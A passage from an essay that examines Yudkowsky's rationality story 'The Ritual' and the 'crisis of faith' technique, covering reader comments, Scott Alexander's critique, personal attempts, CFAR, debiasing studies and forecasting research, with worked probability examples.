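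This is also a good reason for the story to prescribe no ratio. The right number of changes depends on how many of the beliefs were false, which nobody knows. If the order expected, say, one change in three visits, a member with five minuses in a row would feel that a plus was due. He would be following the quota instead of the evidence, and might drop a true belief to look rational. According to the story, a set ratio would have made a mockery of the room.

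### Is it a coin toss?

*Crisis of Faith* opens with a motto by Thor Shenkel, who holds that a crisis is genuine only if it "could just as easily go either way". One reader thought this was a very bad idea, because if a belief can't be justified, a procedure with only a fifty-fifty chance of rejecting it is no better than guessing at random on a multiple-choice test. He recommended setting the belief aside, returning to uncertainty and testing the possibilities from first principles. He also pointed out that being uncertain doesn't mean thinking every possibility is equally likely.

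He is right about coin tosses, but Yudkowsky isn't proposing a coin toss. Later in the essay, Yudkowsky asks for a doubt that would destroy "a false—and only a false—deeply held belief". A coin would destroy true and false beliefs equally often. Yudkowsky wants the outcome to depend on whether the belief is true, which doesn't require equal odds.

Suppose a man is 70% confident in a belief, and his examination leads him to reject false beliefs nine times in ten and true ones one time in ten. The chance that he will reject this belief is (0.3 × 0.9) + (0.7 × 0.1), or 34%, so he can know before he starts that he will probably keep it. But his confidence should rise to about 95% if he keeps it and fall to about 21% if he rejects it. If he decided by tossing a coin instead, his confidence should stay at 70% whatever the result.

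Another reader took the motto to mean that a person should start by treating both answers as equally likely, as if he had no evidence yet. This would work if he then counted all the evidence again, but in a single day he would probably miss some, and a well-supported belief would look weaker than it is. The motto is easy to misread this way, but the more sensible reading of "just as easily" is that the man should be equally willing to reach either answer, whatever the odds.

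### Better off deceived

Yudkowsky also claims in the essay that people are better off believing what is true and rejecting what is false. The first objection came almost at once, from a reader who suspected that many people are, by their own standards, better off deluded, and who asked him to qualify the claim. Others gave the examples of patients who benefit from placebos they believe to be real medicine, and of a false belief shared by a whole community, which may help its members cooperate when each would otherwise gain by cheating. Another example was a widow or widower whose beloved spouse may have been unfaithful.

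"Of course I deliberately did not qualify it," Yudkowsky replied. He wrote that an essay about making a convulsive effort to be rational is not intended for anyone who still wants to qualify the claim. A reader then asked whether he meant that people are always better off with the truth, that they are such poor judges of when a delusion would help them that it is safer to assume the truth is always better, or just that they have to believe the claim for the technique to work. He answered that he meant "you've given up trying to be clever".

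He went on to say that a student of rationality can't do her best while also trying to deceive herself, any more than she could win a hot-dog eating contest with a golf ball in her mouth. He used Jeffreyssai as an example. Jeffreyssai keeps quiet whenever he sets homework without giving the answer, but Yudkowsky asked readers whether they could imagine him lying to his students, or deciding that he would be better off not finding out whether something was true.

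This is a good reply to someone already in the white room. A person who allows for useful delusions will be tempted to count his most cherished belief among them, and then he will never examine it properly. Another reader added in support that by the time people have learned something they would rather not know, it is too late to unlearn it.

But the reply doesn't show that everyone is better off with the truth, so the objection still stands as a claim about people in general. People can also decide not to look before they know what they would find, as when someone chooses not to ask about a new partner's romantic history. Gendlin's line doesn't settle the matter either, because, as one reader noted, knowing a fact is itself something new to endure. A widow who never learned of her husband's affair has lived with its consequences, but not with knowing about it.

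Yudkowsky's claim also has a problem if it is only something people need to believe for the technique to work. They would then be accepting a belief because it is useful, without checking whether it is true, which the technique is supposed to prevent. He would do better to say that people are bad at judging which delusions would help them. That is at least a factual claim, and it may well be right, though he offers no evidence for it in the exchange.

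### The question

Yudkowsky describes the effort in violent terms. He tells readers to punch themselves in the solar plexus, and to stick a knife in their heart and wiggle it. Jeffreyssai doesn't even take a deep breath before he asks himself the question, because "regular breathing was best".

Yudkowsky never says what the question is, so readers have to supply their own. If he had made it about God or quantum mechanics, most readers would have known which answer they wanted Jeffreyssai to reach, and they would have judged his method by whether he reached it. In the comments, Yudkowsky called the story "a bit experimental even as fiction", since it "was written to appear nonspecific".

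## How readers received the story and tried the method

Readers liked "The Ritual" but found little in it to argue about. By June 2025 it had 105 points from votes on LessWrong and 21 comments, while the essay from the day before had 181 points and 250 comments. The story ranks eleventh by points among the fifty posts in LessWrong's archive from a six-week period in 2008. It shows a man getting ready to think, which probably gave readers less to dispute than the essay's claims, such as that Aumann failed to doubt his religion.

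One early reader counted the beisutsukai stories among his favourite posts. He thought they might be less useful than a plain statement of the principle behind them, but then wondered whether they were more useful because they are easier to relate to. Another reader, who had never liked Jeffreyssai, called this instalment the least worth reading. He admitted that his was the kind of thin, derisive comment he had just complained about on his own blog. Yudkowsky answered that tastes differ and that a post's worth depends partly on the reader.

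A later reader liked the idea of a rationality master with students but found Jeffreyssai "intolerably smug", like some of the martial arts instructors he had when he was young. He recommended the gruff boxing trainer from the *Rocky* films as a better model. Yudkowsky seems at least partly aware that Jeffreyssai comes across this way, since a visitor tells him "Oh, stop it" when he says "I concede" in a tone of commanding finality.

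The most practical comment came from a reader who had been reading Julia Galef's book *The Scout Mindset*. After years of teaching people to reason well, Galef had concluded that attitude limits their judgement far more than knowledge does. The reader took the ritual to be a quick, temporary boost to a person's attitude rather than a slow, lasting improvement. He suggested looking for other boosts, because he had just cycled fifty miles and felt much readier to change his mind about something important. He doesn't say that he then did so. A person can feel open-minded after exercise without being so, and would still have to sit down and question the belief, as Jeffreyssai does in the story.

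### Does it beat just thinking it over?

The first serious argument about whether the method is useful was in April 2009. Scott Alexander, then writing as Yvain, had published *Extreme Rationality*, a post about what people who are already intelligent and know some science gain from studying the techniques on Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. He thought rationality was "pretty great", but not as great as everyone on the site seemed to think. He later described the benefit as a three percent gain in productivity rather than Napoleon conquering Europe.

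On 10 April, Yudkowsky gave the crisis of faith as his strongest example of a technique with real-world uses. He said people might need to sit down for a full hour-long crisis only once or twice every year or two, but could practise its components every day.

Alexander replied that most smart people already have a naive version of the technique, which is to stop and consider whether they are wrong when all the evidence is going against them. He argued that the formal version is therefore valuable only if it gets people to do this more often in practical matters, or makes them more likely to reach the right answer when they do. Either way, they also have to act on their conclusion.

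He thought people were unlikely to do it more often. Many had told him about staying up all night agonising over whether to break up with a girlfriend, so he doubted that they neglect practical questions once they feel uneasy about them. He thought the formal version was fairly likely to give better answers, and that people were moderately likely to follow through.

Alexander's estimate is more favourable than it may sound. Suppose, for illustration, that he meant 20%, 70% and 50%, and that the three are independent. The chance that the technique makes people reconsider more often or more accurately is then 1 − (0.8 × 0.3), or 76%. Halving this to allow for follow-through gives 38%. But he called his estimate an upper bound because people would also have to learn to use the technique regularly and correctly, and he doubted that most would learn this from reading a blog post.

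He also distrusted his own confidence that the advice ought to work. He had been reading about medicine, where doctors who know a lot about the liver can be sure a chemical will cure liver disease until a study finds that it does nothing. He pointed out that anyone unbiased enough to succeed at a crisis of faith may be unbiased enough to succeed without one. The technique might even do harm if people feel they have to reject an old but correct belief to show how rational they are.

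That worry also applies to the story. A member of Jeffreyssai's order whose plus column is still empty has a reason to want a mark there, whatever the belief.

### A free afternoon in a coffee shop

Alexander asked readers how often they had used the formal technique on something they wouldn't otherwise have questioned, and whether they had changed their minds. One woman replied that she had met someone at an Overcoming Bias meetup who had gone through a full crisis of faith because of the essay. This person had changed their mind about something important, which affected what they did in practice. She thought the technique would be hugely valuable if everyone did this once every three years with something equally important.

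Her own attempt went less well. Shortly after the essay appeared, she went to a coffee shop on a free afternoon and listed topics that might deserve a crisis. She picked the most emotionally difficult one, got a little way in, and changed her mind about whether she wanted to think it through. She then tried a practical question and got further, with "some but not huge change" to her beliefs and habits.

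She had divided the technique into steps, and wrote out her answers because this made difficult thoughts easier to follow. After picking a question, she looked for something she cared about that depended on having the right answer, whether or not she already believed it. She then listed her reasons for wanting to keep the belief even if it was false, and checked whether they outweighed her reasons for wanting the truth. Next, she tried to create doubt by looking for the points she was most afraid to consider, asking what people she respected would balk at, and comparing the belief with her past errors, much as Jeffreyssai brings his fourteen oversights to mind. She never got to the last step, which was the crisis of faith itself.

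She may be too modest here, since looking for the most painful weak points is already part of the technique in *Crisis of Faith*. But she didn't finish, and the account of the stranger's success is second-hand, with no topic given. Neither account shows that the new belief was better than the old one. Readers who never tried the technique, or tried it without success, also had less reason to write in.

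Another commenter thought that needing a crisis of faith is itself a symptom of bad thinking, because a master of rationality shouldn't hold any belief so tightly that dropping it takes special effort. He said his own last crisis had been at eighteen, and ordinary effort had been enough ever since. Someone replied that this would be fine for such masters, but that he didn't know any. He asked how the commenter could tell that he wasn't just failing to notice the beliefs he held most tightly.

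The commenter conceded that he might have beliefs so firm that they looked to him like facts about the world. He had also used several of Yudkowsky's techniques with good results, but he only counted a change of one's entire worldview as a crisis, so much of the disagreement was about the word "crisis". The reply to him is still a good one, because a person can't search for false beliefs by how those beliefs feel. A reader of "The Ritual" quoted Kathryn Schulz's book *Being Wrong*, which says that being wrong "feels like being right". Yudkowsky evidently agrees that masters aren't exempt, since a master in his story has a room for doubting his beliefs, with seven marks on the wall.

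In 2012, LessWrong reposted the old essays in sequence for people to discuss again. "The Ritual" drew one comment, from a reader who quoted the story's line about there being "no point in having the room". The reader asked whether anyone had used the technique or performed a ritual like Jeffreyssai's in the four years since the story was published, but nobody answered.

### Four attempts at seven pages

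*Crisis of Faith case study* (2023), by a writer who calls himself Malcolm, is the most detailed report of a crisis. In it he published notes he made one evening in January 2017 while reading the first seven pages of *Reinventing the Sacred* by the biologist Stuart Kauffman. Kauffman rejects reductionism, roughly the view that everything can be explained by its smallest parts. Malcolm was a reductionist, largely because of Yudkowsky's essays.

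At first he mostly defended himself. He wrote that Kauffman was "not exactly doing a good job" of showing that he wasn't nuts, and went back to several LessWrong posts for support. He also noticed that he had motives on both sides, since he wanted to agree with a friend and to stay a good rationalist. He decided that Kauffman had confused two kinds of reductionism, one about what exists and one about how to study it. Then he reread the pages and found that Kauffman distinguished the two on page 3.

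Malcolm next asked himself why reductionism mattered to him, and how he would go wrong without it. He answered that it protected him from certain mistakes, such as believing in the supernatural, so he could consider any other view that avoided them. He began to feel curious, though twenty minutes earlier the thought of having to redefine the word "real" had annoyed him. He went to bed still stuck on the seven pages, but excited about it.

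His question resembles the step where the woman in the coffee shop listed her reasons for keeping a belief. He found a purpose that the belief served, then realised that something else might serve it too. This seems a useful addition to the essay's techniques, because it gives a person less to lose by examining the belief. Malcolm could also discover that he had misread page 3 because he had the book in front of him, while Jeffreyssai has only a blank wall and can't discover that he misheard his visitor.

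It is less clear what Malcolm changed his mind about. By 2023 he no longer called himself a reductionist, but he found it hard to say how much the evening had contributed. One reader objected that reductionists already accept that it is useful to describe the world at several levels, so he saw no real disagreement and no opportunity for a crisis. He asked for a couple of specific beliefs that Malcolm had replaced. He also suspected that Malcolm had kept improving Kauffman's argument until he could accept it. People who try hard to be fair to the other side risk being persuaded by an argument that nobody on that side made.

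Yudkowsky describes a large change of mind of his own in *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, a December 2025 essay about staying calm in the face of disaster. As a teenager, he tried to speed up the development of self-improving AI, which he now calls a mistake. He writes that he reviewed what he had done wrong and changed his policies, and that some of these changes became the Sequences. He made no great show of regret because he didn't want the story to be about his feelings. He doesn't mention a crisis of faith or setting aside a day for one. His calm review sounds more like Jeffreyssai's regular breathing than the knife in the heart that Yudkowsky recommended in 2007.

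### Powers that nobody tested

People still read the essay together. A reading group that meets at Lighthaven, a venue in Berkeley, linked to it in the announcement for its meeting of 27 May 2025. According to *Lighthaven Sequences Reading Group #37* (2025), the announcement for the next meeting, members read for up to twenty minutes beforehand and then discuss the reading in random groups over pizza. Reading and discussing the essay this way is not the same as attempting a crisis of faith.

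The harshest recent judgement is in *Extreme Rationality: Still Not That Great* (June 2026), whose title refers to Alexander's. The writer was a main organiser of LessWrong events in St Petersburg for two years, practised the techniques of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), and set up a course that failed. CFAR began in 2012 with the aim of turning Yudkowsky's ideas into skills people could learn. The writer found almost all of its techniques useless, and concludes that the promise of "Beisutsukai powers" deserved far more testing and scepticism than it got.

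The organiser gives little weight to this personal experience and admits that blaming a group's ideology is more comforting than blaming oneself. CFAR's own study compared people before and after a workshop and found no significant improvement in their cognitive biases. But it had too few participants to detect even three of the four biases it tested, so the workshops might still have helped.

The organiser also objects that people already do most of what such techniques prescribe, without noticing. They will sometimes miss something, but a person who ran a formal procedure on every decision would become neurotic, and the technique includes no way to tell which decisions need it. This objection repeats Alexander's naive version and adds the risk of neurosis. It is weaker against the crisis of faith than against the everyday techniques, because Yudkowsky gives five signs that a belief needs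 a crisis of faith and expects people to stage one very rarely.

Another argument is that holding on to a belief can be sensible. A scientist who keeps developing one theory may do more for science than one who keeps weighing all of them, and constantly revising beliefs takes time and causes distress. These reasons may justify working on a theory for years, but the scientist can do that without being sure the theory is true. Someone who has spent twenty years on a theory has good reason to spend one day asking whether it is true.

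### Two instructions and a forecasting tournament

Nobody in these exchanges cites a controlled trial of the crisis of faith, but psychologists have tested some parts of it. One experiment comes close to testing Alexander's question of whether specific advice works better than good intentions.

Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston (1984), in *Considering the Opposite*, recruited students who strongly supported or opposed the death penalty. The students read about two studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it doesn't. Those who got no special instructions rated the study they agreed with as the better one and became more convinced of their existing views. Asking a second group to be as objective and unbiased as possible made little difference. The researchers told a third group to ask at each step whether they would have judged the study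 the same way if it had produced the opposite result. These students rated the two studies more evenly and didn't become more extreme.

The second group's failure supports Yudkowsky's view that a sense of duty isn't enough. The successful instruction also resembles his advice to imagine what a sceptic would say, and the students tried it on opinions they really held. But they were judging new evidence under a researcher's instructions, and the exercise took minutes. Jeffreyssai has to judge the evidence he already has, on a matter more central to his life than the death penalty probably was to most of the students. The experiment could measure whether the students were even-handed, but not whether they were right.

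Looking for opposing arguments can also backfire. In *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002), Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker had people read about a nineteenth-century war and list ways it could have ended differently. People asked for ten saw the actual outcome as more inevitable than people asked for two, apparently because they struggled to think of ten and took the difficulty as a sign that there weren't many. This result about a distant war may not carry over to cherished beliefs. If it does, someone who spends hours trying to think of objections could become more confident because the search was hard. Looking for the one objection that hurts most, as Yudkowsky advises, should be safer than trying to fill a list.

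Research on forecasters makes the ritual look less promising. In *Small Steps to Accuracy*, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues (2020) analysed a four-year tournament with over 400,000 predictions on almost 500 geopolitical questions, which people could revise as news came in. The most accurate forecasters updated often and in small steps, while the less skilled tended to confirm their first judgement or to make rare, large revisions. Jeffreyssai, by contrast, has used his white room only seven times, and each time he either keeps the belief he is examining or changes his mind.

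But small steps didn't necessarily make the forecasters accurate. Those who took small steps did better because their first forecasts were better, and a person who starts near the right answer doesn't need to move far. The questions also had definite answers, and presumably few forecasters had organized their lives around a particular answer. The ritual is for someone who may have started far from the truth and ignored the evidence for years.

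A large, sudden change of mind can be justified when someone has failed to make many small ones. Suppose a man is 90% confident in a belief, and over the years he explains away ten independent pieces of evidence, each 1.3 times as likely if the belief is false as if it is true. The first piece alone should have lowered his confidence only to about 87%. All ten together are about 13.8 times as likely if the belief is false, so his odds should fall from 9:1 to 9:13.8, or about 39% confidence. If he finally counts them all in one afternoon, he will be right to change his mind abruptly, though he would have done better to count each one when it came.
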